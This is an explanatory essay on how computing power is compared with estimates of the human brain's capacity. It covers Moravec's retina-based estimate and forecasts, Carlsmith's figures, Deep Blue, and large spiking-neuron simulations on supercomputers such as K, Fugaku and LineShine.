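# Measuring computers against the human brain, and why a small fraction of its capacity alarms some writers

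## What is being compared: operations, connections and training

People who forecast artificial intelligence have long expressed the power of computers as a fraction of the human brain's. The best-known of these forecasts come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both tried to work out when available hardware would match the brain. Other writers have put particular machines at a thousandth of a brain, or at one percent. Any such fraction needs a number for the machine and a number for the brain. The machine's number comes from its manufacturer or from a speed test, but no instrument can measure the brain's, so researchers have to infer a *brain estimate*, a figure for the computing rate that would be enough to do what the brain does.

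The choice of estimate can matter more than anything else in the comparison. Nvidia's V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10^14 (a hundred trillion) arithmetical operations a second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, which would give the V100 a tenth of the brain's capacity. He also reports estimates as high as 10^20, scaled up from artificial neural networks that mimic the retina, though he gives them little weight. At 10^20, the V100 would have a millionth of the brain's capacity.

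Some writers find even small fractions alarming for three reasons. Computing power has grown by repeated doubling, so a machine with a thousandth of the brain's capacity may be only ten doublings away from matching it. Machines already do a great deal with a small fraction of that capacity, so some people expect them to far exceed human ability once they have all of it. And sufficient hardware may exist before anyone has created the software, so the first capable program could immediately run on many existing machines.

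### Operations per second

A computer can store a number the way scientists write one, as a string of digits and an exponent, such as 6.02 × 10^23. Programmers call this a floating-point number because the exponent shifts the decimal point. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and a computer's speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. A speed of 10^15 FLOP/s is one petaFLOP/s, and a thousand times that, 10^18 FLOP/s, is one exaFLOP/s.

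Older comparisons, including Moravec's, use MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as doing arithmetic, copying a number or checking which of two numbers is larger. Because not every instruction does arithmetic, there is no fixed rate for converting MIPS to FLOP/s. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the full report behind the summary, Carlsmith (2020) lists past estimates in calculations, bits and FLOP side by side and notes that he has not investigated how the units convert.

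A computer's speed also depends on how it is measured. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer at the top of the TOP500 ranking, reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on the ranking's standard test, about 80 percent of its theoretical peak of 2.736, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The precision of the numbers makes a much larger difference. Scientific work usually needs 64 binary digits (bits) per number, while AI systems often manage with eight or even four, and a chip can do many more operations per second at lower precision. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists the American machine Lux at 317 petaFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 20 exaFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 40 exaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. At an estimated 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, Lux is equivalent to 317 brains when counting 64-bit operations and 40,000 when counting 4-bit operations.

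### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain's signalling cells are neurons. A typical neuron receives signals through branching extensions called dendrites and sends them out along a single long fibre, the axon. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and a brief electrical pulse, the spike, travels down the axon. The axon branches at its end, and each branch meets another cell at a synapse. A spike that arrives there can release chemicals across a narrow gap, which make the receiving neuron more or less likely to produce its own spike.

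Synapses differ in how strongly they pass a spike on. Neuroscientists often summarise this strength as one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with experience, which is a large part of how brains learn. This outline omits other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that drift widely between cells and currents that pass directly between some neurons. Carlsmith's best guess is that these mechanisms matter but would not greatly increase the computing power needed to match the brain, though he does not claim that neuroscience has settled the point.

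The human brain is usually said to have 100 billion (10^11) neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, could find no measurement behind that number, which became standard around 1991. The figure of 86 billion comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely calculated that a sample this small can only place the average for men between 73 and 99 billion, and that a later study of five women's brains, using the same technique, places the average for women between 61 and 73 billion. No one has explained the gap between the two studies.

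Synapses are even harder to count. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects figures ranging from 1,000 synapses per neuron, in a standard textbook, to almost 30,000, in one study of a small sample of cortex. Nowinski calculates the total by multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron and halving the result, because every synapse belongs to two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. With 86 billion neurons, the total is between about 4 × 10^13 and a little over 10^15. Most comparisons with computers use 10^14 to 10^15.

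Carlsmith thinks an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second is most plausible, well below the ten or even a hundred that some earlier estimates assumed. Multiplying by the number of synapses gives roughly 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second across the whole brain. Converting that count into FLOP/s requires deciding how many arithmetical operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each arrival, so the result is loose. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper that measures civilisations by their computing power, adopts 10^16 FLOP/s and reports a hundredfold band around it. It treats the "brain-equivalent" as a convenient unit, without claiming that so much digital computing would reproduce a mind.

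All of this activity runs on about 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that LineShine draws 42.22 megawatts, enough to power about two million brains. If 10^15 FLOP/s is anywhere near right, the brain is extremely energy-efficient, and more so if the true figure is higher. But the rate can't be calculated from energy use, because nobody knows how much useful computation the brain gets from each watt.

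### Why the comparisons use powers of ten

On a logarithmic scale, each equal step multiplies the value by ten and is called an order of magnitude, so 10^15 is one step above 10^14 and five steps below 10^20. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing them means subtracting the exponents. A computer running at 10^12 FLOP/s therefore has 10^-3, or one-thousandth, of the brain's capacity if the brain is estimated at 10^15 FLOP/s.

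These figures are too far apart to show clearly on a linear scale. If 10^20 FLOP/s were one metre from zero on a ruler, 10^15 would be a hundredth of a millimetre from zero, and the V100 would be closer still. Published brain estimates spread even further, with the research project AI Impacts (2015) finding a range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, or sixteen powers of ten. Much of the spread comes from disagreement over how much biology a computer would have to copy, from the average activity of groups of cells down to the behaviour of molecules. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for this reason.

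Logarithmic scales also suit growth, because anything that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line, with a little over three doublings per step. They also make it easier to see which disagreements matter. Goriely's neuron counts range from 61 to 99 billion, which is about a fifth of one step, so the dispute has almost no effect on a brain estimate. But a large error can look modest on a logarithmic chart. An error of two steps is the difference between needing one $10,000 chip and needing a hundred.

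How the same machines compare with the brain therefore depends heavily on which estimate of the brain's capacity is used. The H100, two generations after the 2017 V100, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, based on the total Zanichelli and colleagues give for a cluster of 100,000, so a single chip now matches Carlsmith's figure for the brain. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s in the largest known AI data centres. That equals 15.8 million brains if the estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s, but 158 if it is 10^20.

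### Rate, connections and training

The fractions so far have measured processing rate. Writers also use "capacity" to mean the number of a machine's connections or the amount of computation used to train it, and a machine can be close to the brain on one of these measures and far from it on another.

Artificial neural networks and brains can be compared by their number of connections, without using FLOP/s. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units that pass numbers to each other. Its *parameters* are adjustable numbers, most of which determine how strongly one unit affects the next. The parallel with synaptic weights has some basis in biology. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a review of research on human brain tissue, describes synapses as the place where the brain both transmits signals and stores information. A network with 10^12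 parameters has one percent as many connections as a brain with 10^14 synapses, or a tenth of a percent if the brain has 10^15. This comparison assumes that one parameter is equivalent to about one synapse, which is a large assumption because a synapse is a living structure whose strength varies over several timescales.

Training sets a network's parameters. A computer runs the network on example after example and adjusts the parameters a little each time, and *training compute* is the total FLOP this takes. Training can take far more FLOP than a single use of the network. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. AlphaGo Zero played some five million games against itself to learn the board game Go. The human counterpart would be all the computation a brain does while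 a person grows up and learns. Over thirty years at 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to around 10^24 FLOP, about 100,000 times as much as ResNet-152's training.

ResNet-152 also shows how loosely these quantities are related. It uses 10^10 FLOP/s to process one picture a second, a hundred-thousandth of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. At 100,000 pictures a second, on hardware fast enough to keep up, it uses 10^15 FLOP/s, which equals that estimate, but its connections and training are unchanged. A new chip likewise has its full processing rate without any training. Nor does training compute depend on speed. A V100 working at its peak would finish 10^19 FLOP in about 28 hours and a computer a hundred times slower would need nearly four months, but the total compute, and the resulting network, could be the same.

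So "one percent of a brain" is incomplete until the speaker names the quantity being compared and, for a rate or a training total, the brain estimate behind it. Someone may own a computer fast enough to run a system as capable as a person and still lack the computing power, or the data, to train one. Carlsmith makes this point about his own figures and warns that, even if they are right, they do not imply that such systems will arrive soon.

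A computer with a high processing rate may still lack the memory to store the brain's connections. Nowinski calculated the storage needed just to list the brain's synapses, recording which two neurons each one joins and at which of their terminals. At 14 bytes per synapse, with 86 billion neurons and 10,000 synapses each, the list takes up about 6 petabytes (6 × 10^15 bytes). Lux equals 317 brains by its 64-bit processing rate, but it has only 1.1 petabytes of fast memory attached to its processors. That memory could hold the list for one brain only if the low count of 1,000 synapses per neuron is right, which would shrink the list to 0.6 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity, along with the speed of the links between chips, is now the main hardware bottleneck in simulating mammalian brains.

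## Moravec's retina estimate and a chess machine at one-thirtieth of a brain

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing capacity by starting with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scaling up. He had worked on computer vision since the early 1970s and knew roughly how many instructions a program needs to find an edge in a picture, which the retina also does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, and predicted that cheap computers would reach that speed in the 2020s.

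### From the retina to the whole brain

Light-sensitive cells in the retina pass signals through several layers of neurons to the ganglion cells, whose axons, about a million of them, form the optic nerve. Moravec took each axon to report on one patch of the image, signalling a difference in brightness across the patch (an edge) or a change over time (motion). One image therefore involves about a million detections, and he judged that the retina gets through about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for a single detection of the same kind. The rest is multiplication:

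- One image takes 10^6 detections × 100 instructions, or 10^8 instructions.
- Ten images a second take 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- A brain 100,000 times the size of the retina takes 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

The factor of 100,000 is a round number. In his 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec counted only the layer of the retina that processes the image, which is a tenth of a millimetre thick and weighs about 0.02 grams. A 1,500-gram brain is about 75,000 times heavier.

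Moravec's total of 10^14 instructions a second is for efficient programs. He assumed that such a program could reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together without copying the individual cells, as an edge detector does for a piece of retina. Dividing that total among 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

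Moravec found some support for his retina estimate in the brain's memory. If each of 10^14 synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers had usually come with about one megabyte for each MIPS, a ratio that would give the brain about 100 million MIPS, in line with his estimate. But that ratio reflects what customers chose to buy, and Moravec listed machines that depart from it, such as security cameras that store many megabytes for each MIPS, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

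Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing capacity rose a hundredfold over his career. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his first figure, written up in 1974, was about 10^12 operations a second, which he got by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. His figure for the retina stayed at 10^9 throughout, so the last tenfold rise came entirely from the change in scaling.

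### How far the retina can be trusted

Carlsmith notes that, besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate where a moving object is going, adjust to different lighting and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Moravec's estimate of 1,000 MIPS does not include these extra functions, but they may not require much more computation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, says that most of the computation in a working model of the retina would probably go into passing signals forward through the layers, and that adaptation to light would add less.

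Estimates based on artificial neural networks are much higher still. Researchers train a network to predict when ganglion cells will spike, then count the operations it uses. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. They predict responses to natural images better than various other models do, but Carlsmith is very unsure of the numbers, which depend heavily on the size of the input image and on how the networks would scale up to a million ganglion cells. He also thinks the networks may use many more operations than the task requires.

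There is as much room for disagreement about the step from the retina to the brain. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, was one of several readers whose objections the journal published with Moravec's replies. Another was Anders Sandberg, who argued that volume is a poor guide because the retina has to be flat to catch light, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to count neurons. The retina has about 10^8 and he gave the brain 10^11 to 10^12, so the factor is 1,000 to 10,000 and the total falls to between 10^12 and 10^13. (Sandberg wrote that Moravec's estimate might therefore be too small, but a smaller factor means that it is too large.)

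Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, so it should get as much computation as it can from each unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He accepted that the retina might still be unrepresentative of the brain. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, evolution may have packed computation into it more densely than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make his total too high. His total would be too low if the need for transparency ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

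Carlsmith puts the factor between 10^3 and 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The table below shows the brain's total operations per second for three of these factors, treating one instruction as roughly one FLOP.

| Rate for the retina | Brain = 1,000 retinas | Brain = 100,000 retinas | Brain = 1,000,000 retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 (Moravec) | 10^12 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
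| 10^13 (network models, low) | 10^16 | 10^18 | 10^19 |
| 10^14 (network models, high) | 10^17 | 10^19 | 10^20 |

So the same method can give a total a hundred times lower than Moravec's or a million times higher. Meister doesn't think the retina is especially simple compared with other neural circuits, and he was sympathetic to scaling up from it to get an upper limit on the computation needed to simulate the brain. He expects human-level AI to need less, because synapses are noisy and the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single quantity, which silicon doesn't need to do. Carlsmith puts more weight on modelling the signals between neurons, which gives him 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Moravec's figure is towards the bottom of that range.

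### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec wanted the estimate partly to answer the many experienced researchers who thought human-level machines were centuries away because half a century of work had barely produced the abilities of an insect. He replied that they had been using computers with roughly an insect's processing power. From 1960 to 1990, a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS, a hundred-millionth of his brain estimate.

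Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful over those decades, but AI researchers had less and less to spend on each machine. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, traced the decline from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations at the end of that decade. Each supplied about 1 MIPS. Some of the field's leaders also saw no need for more computing power. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

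After 1990 the price of a researcher's computer stopped falling and its speed began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs started to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Moravec matched abilities to speeds in computer vision, the field he knew best. A program could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow a complex grey patch at 10 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS.

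If he was right, thirty years of slow progress was weak evidence of what faster machines would do, which removed one of the main reasons for thinking human-level AI was remote. This conclusion doesn't depend on an accurate estimate of the brain's capacity. Even if that capacity is equivalent to only 10^12 instructions per second, a 1-MIPS computer has just a millionth of it. Moravec compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century. Such forecasts disturbed some people. Elon University notes the consternation over his book *Mind Children* in its record of a 1995 prediction, and quotes him as expecting that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots.

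Hanson thought the history proved less than Moravec claimed. If processing power set the pace, he asked, why not dismiss most AI researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest? Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. Hanson pointed out that Moravec then needed to specify how many trials the work would take and how that number depended on the number of researchers. Moravec had no figures for this.

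Hanson also questioned Moravec's examples of chess, vision and speech. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected a lack of processing power to hold them back. They had instead chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was a program's lack of knowledge, and Moravec's record of vision and speech gave no evidence that faster computers would help with those. Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, recalled the "fifth generation" AI project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second but had achieved little. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while the computers of early AI had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million.

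The mouse comparison is a good argument that 1 MIPS was too little, but it doesn't show that 100 million MIPS would be enough. For that, Moravec relied mostly on his expectation that engineers could find the programs by trial and error, as evolution had.

### Deep Blue

Chess escaped the long stall because computer companies wanted the publicity and lent chess programmers their best machines. IBM's Deep Blue, which played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, had 256 chips built only for chess and examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to keep up, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. That fraction applies only to chess, because Deep Blue's general-purpose processors supplied about 1,000 MIPS, or a hundred-thousandth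 of a brain.

Kasparov won the 1996 match against Deep Blue after losing the first game. In May 1997, against an improved version, he won the first game, lost the second, drew three and resigned the last. He said he had sensed an "alien intelligence" in its play. Deep Blue's builders credited it only with a large store of openings and endings, carefully tuned rules for scoring positions, and enough speed to look ahead fourteen half-moves on average. They did not claim it was intelligent.

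Moravec estimated that the brain was thirty times as powerful as Deep Blue, and he argued that Kasparov still did not win easily because brains are badly suited to chess. Evolution shaped them to find food and escape predators, and even the best player in history might be able to apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to a board game. If so, Kasparov and Deep Blue had about equal power available for chess, which fits the closeness of the match. Moravec concluded that the match supported his retina estimate.

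But nobody had measured how much of Kasparov's brain he could apply to chess. Moravec's figure of one-thirtieth is Deep Blue's speed divided by his own estimate of the brain's speed, so a different estimate would have given a different fraction. If the brain runs at 10^13 instructions a second, Kasparov used about a third of it, and if it runs at 10^16, he used about one part in three thousand. Moravec's account of the brain does not make any of these fractions more likely than the others. He put human ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which means that people apply less than one part in 10^14 of their brainpower to arithmetic. The fraction for chess could fall almost anywhere between that and full efficiency.

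The match could set a minimum for the brain's computing power only if Deep Blue used about as little computation as such play requires. Moravec's 1974 figure of 10^12 would then look too low, because it would give Deep Blue the power of three brains, and a player with one brain could hardly have held it so close. But later chess programs have shown that Deep Blue used far more computation than necessary. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment with the program Stockfish 8, which rated 3,400 under tournament conditions, against a little over 2,800 for Kasparov at his 1997 level. Slowed to the speed of a 1997 personal computer, it still rated about 3,000. The experimenter estimated that it would fall to Kasparov's level on a 486, a type of personal computer already on sale in 1994. It had an advantage over the programs of the time, since *Measuring hardware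 overhang* gives its memory as one gigabyte, which was almost unheard of on a 486.

Moravec rated personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993 and 30 MIPS in 1995. So by his measure, a machine with between a ten-millionth and a three-millionth of a brain's capacity could have matched Kasparov, given software that did not yet exist. The experimenter estimated that better programs had improved performance by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Moravec's units suggest a factor closer to 100,000, but he got his figure of 3 million MIPS by converting the speed of specialised chips, and no general-purpose computer ran at that speed in the match. On either estimate, the one-thirtieth figure depends at least as much on how chess programs of the 1990s worked as on the brain.

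So Deep Blue gives little support to Moravec's estimate of the brain's capacity, though it is better evidence for the claim that machines can do a great deal with a small fraction of that capacity. The Stockfish result strengthens that claim considerably. But both results come from chess, which Moravec himself says people play inefficiently. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the brain at seeing and moving, so a machine with the same small fraction of its capacity may fall far short of human performance at those tasks.

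In the 1998 commentary, Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, took Deep Blue as a sign that the hardware for human-level AI already existed. He suggested that 256 reprogrammable chips, at about $20 each, could do the work of Deep Blue's chess chips. They could be added to a good desktop computer for less than $6,000 and then set to other tasks, leaving only the programming to be done. Moravec was interested but cautious. Six years earlier he had tried to run a robot's mapping program on a specialised machine with 4,096 processors, but delays in passing data between them had limited it to about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop computer. Chess suits specialised hardware unusually well because it repeats the same small calculation millions of times, so other programs would not necessarily run at Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS.

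### The forecast and the hardware

In 1998 the largest supercomputers could already do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million within about a decade. But he saw no reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on imitating a person when people were plentiful. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. The computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. He extended this curve, much as Kurzweil later did, and concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

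Moravec soon allowed more time. In 1999 he wrote that a typical personal computer was a million times too weak and that closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years, which means between 2029 and 2039. A millionfold increase takes twenty doublings, so he was now assuming one every 18 to 24 months, although the same article said computing power had doubled every year in the 1990s. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), an updated version that went online in 2009, puts the remaining gap at ten thousandfold and the time needed to close it at 20 or 30 years, which means between 2028 and 2038.

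Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, read the 2009 text as lengthening Moravec's forecast and suggested that he had seen hardware prices falling more slowly. The 2009 forecast is later than his 1998 one, but the delay and the remark about cost reductions that Grace quotes had both already appeared in 1999. In context, the remark seems to mean that robot builders had once bought cheaper machines of the same speed but were now getting faster ones for the same money.

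The original forecast has held up well on processing speed. Grace converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using a rough relationship between the two measures in past computers. By that conversion, the V100, a $10,000 chip in 2020, is about three times as fast as Moravec's estimate for a brain, which works out to around $3,000 per brain. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the chip matches one brain for $10,000. Either way, the price per brain was within a factor of ten of his $1,000 target at the start of the decade he had named, though these figures use the chip's peak speed, which overstates its performance, and leave out the price of the rest of the computer. The newer H100 is about ten times faster than the V100.

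Memory has also lagged behind speed by this measure. At a megabyte for each MIPS, a computer equivalent to Moravec's estimate of the brain would have 100 terabytes of memory. The supercomputer Lux has more than 3,000 times the 64-bit speed of such a machine, but only 11 times as much fast memory.

His $1,000 threshold also looks far too strict. Grace calculated that a machine at that price, working 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost about 16 cents an hour, several hundred times less than it could earn. She expected someone to build a human-level AI once the hardware cost $1 million, which would be more than a decade before his date. By 2015, on her figures, enough computing power to match Moravec's estimate for the brain cost about $3 an hour. She wrote that if he was right about the brain and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

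Robots have improved more slowly than chips. In 1999 Moravec thought that 1,000 MIPS, which he called the mental power of a guppy, would be enough to guide working robots reliably through unfamiliar buildings, and that such machines were less than a decade away. By 2008 robot builders had that much computing speed, but it had not been enough. The 2008 version of the article raises the guppy figure to 10,000 MIPS and the requirement for a general household robot with the mind of a lizard from 5,000 MIPS to 20,000, while keeping the arrival date of 2010. By then Seegrid, a company Moravec had helped found, had sold about a dozen robots, which pulled loads around warehouses and factories along routes that a person had shown them.

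In the 2008 article, Moravec said it would count against his view that greater computing power leads to human abilities if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after their computers had matched the whole brain. It is hard to know when computers have reached that point. A robot that fails with 10^14 operations a second may lack the right program, or it may have only a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing power. The network models of the retina would imply the latter if the brain is equivalent to 100,000 retinas, since it would then need 10^18 operations a second.

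## Supercomputers that simulate one percent of a brain

Moravec wanted programs that do what the brain does without copying its cells. Neuroscientists who simulate brains instead copy the cells in simplified form and record how the network behaves. In 2013 a team from Japan and Germany ran the largest such simulation up to that time on K, a Japanese supercomputer. *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), an announcement by RIKEN, the institute that housed K, gives the network's size as 1 percent of the brain's. K took 40 minutes to simulate one second of the network's activity.

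### One second in forty minutes

The network had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, spread over 82,944 processors. The team, led by the neuroscientist Markus Diesmann, used a free program called NEST. As *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* explains, NEST is for "single-compartment" neurons, which have one voltage for the whole cell and leave out its branching shape. In a typical model, each arriving spike changes the voltage and the change gradually leaks away. The neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold, as a real one does.

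The team connected the neurons at random. In a real brain, the pattern of connections gives different regions different functions, but K's network had no such regions and no task to perform. The team ran the simulation to test the limits of the software and the computer, and RIKEN said it was "not supposed to provide new insight into the brain".

The 1 percent figure is also rough. K's network had 2 percent as many neurons as a brain with 86 billion. It had 1 percent as many synapses if the brain has 10^15, or 10 percent if the brain has 10^14.

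K's speed was about 10^16 FLOP/s. Dice's *Supercomputer launches world's largest neuronal network simulation* (2013) gives 10.5 petaFLOP/s on the standard test and 11.3 in theory. That is ten times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain's performance, yet K simulated only a tiny part of a brain:

- Forty minutes is 2,400 seconds, so the network ran at 1/2,400 of the speed of living tissue.
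- One percent of a brain at 1/2,400 of its speed is equivalent to about 0.0004 percent of a brain running in real time, or one part in 240,000.
- K had the power of ten brains by Carlsmith's estimate, so there is a gap of a factor of 2.4 million between the power it had and the amount of brain it simulated.

Counting the network as 2 percent of a brain halves the gap to 1.2 million. Going from 1 percent of a brain to a whole one would take seven doublings of computing power, but the simulation would still run at 1/2,400 of normal speed. Bringing it up to real time would take another eleven doublings, which someone who hears only "1 percent of a brain" might overlook.

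### Memory and communication

Arithmetic cannot account for most of the 40 minutes. At 10^16 FLOP/s, K could have done 2.4 × 10^19 operations in that time, or more than two million for each synapse. If every neuron had fired ten times during the simulated second, K would have had over 200,000 operations for each spike arriving at a synapse. Adding a synaptic weight to a neuron's voltage takes one operation, plus some more if the synapse also changes in strength.

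Most of the delay comes from moving data. Processors work fastest on data stored together in memory, but a spike goes to thousands of neurons whose records are scattered, so the processor has to fetch each record separately to do a little arithmetic on it. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) reports that, for networks of simple neurons, delivering spikes limits speed more than updating the neurons or sending messages between the computer's nodes (its separate units of processors and memory).

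Messages become a serious problem on larger machines. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine. Its messages averaged 357 bytes, but network links typically need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to work at full speed. Because a real spike takes time to travel along an axon, the program can hold spikes until they are due, bundle those going the same way, and do other calculations while they travel. Even so, the simulation sustained only 24.4 petaFLOP/s, about 1 percent of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. LineShine reached 80 percent of its peak on the TOP500 test, which suits such machines much better.

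Memory also sets the minimum size of the machine. The simulation on K used 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons (those that make other neurons more likely to fire) and about a petabyte in total. Feng and colleagues saved memory by not storing synapses. Whenever a neuron fires, their program recomputes its connections and their strengths, using a random-number generator started from the same seed each time. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use in a test to 22 percent of what it had been. The full simulation still needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes to hold the network in memory. Those nodes have a combined peak of about 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than 500 times Carlsmith's estimate for a brain.

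The program saves this memory by recreating synapses, which works only if they never change. A network that learned from experience would have to store each synapse's current strength. At 24 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses would take up 2.4 petabytes.

### Larger and more detailed simulations

Researchers have since increased the number of neurons and the detail of each one, but no simulation has yet combined a human-sized network with highly detailed neurons. The table lists the main simulations.

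| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model of the neuron | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network on K, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Single compartment | 2,400 times slower than real time |
| Macaque visual cortex on 32 V100 chips, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Single compartment | About 15 times slower |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 times slower |
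| Human-sized network on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Single compartment, fixed synapses | Not reported |
| Cortex-sized network on JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Single compartment | Projection only |

The mouse simulation is the most detailed. Researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments to follow electrical signals along its branches. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) presents it as a way to study how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages a network. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that even much smaller simulations with this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

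The extra detail required far more computation. Fugaku's 442 petaFLOP/s equals 442 brains by Carlsmith's estimate, but the machine simulated about 0.01 percent of a human brain's neurons at 1/32 of real speed. Adjusted for speed, Fugaku therefore had about 120 million times the estimated computing power of the part of the brain it simulated. That ratio is a hundred times larger than K's when both are counted by neurons. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.3 petaFLOP/s for the run, less than 2 percent of Fugaku's capacity.

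Simple neurons take much less computation to simulate. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 areas of a macaque monkey's cortex that deal with vision. They used 32 V100 chips, one for each area, because a chip's memory could not hold two areas. Each chip has a low-precision peak of a little over 10^14 FLOP/s, so together the chips have the power of about four human brains by Carlsmith's estimate. The simulation had about one twenty-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain and ran at a fifteenth of real speed. It therefore fell short of what Carlsmith's estimate implies by a factor of about a million. This is close to K's gap, even though the chips and software were several years newer.

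The same group, which includes Diesmann, expects to fit a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a European supercomputer, while storing every synapse individually. Golosio and colleagues had only run a random network of 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 chips of another machine, Leonardo. Futurism nonetheless reported that the team had already demonstrated the larger network on JUPITER. To estimate the needs of larger networks, the team had four processes each build their share of one, without simulating any spikes. This tests whether the network would fit in memory, not how fast it would run.

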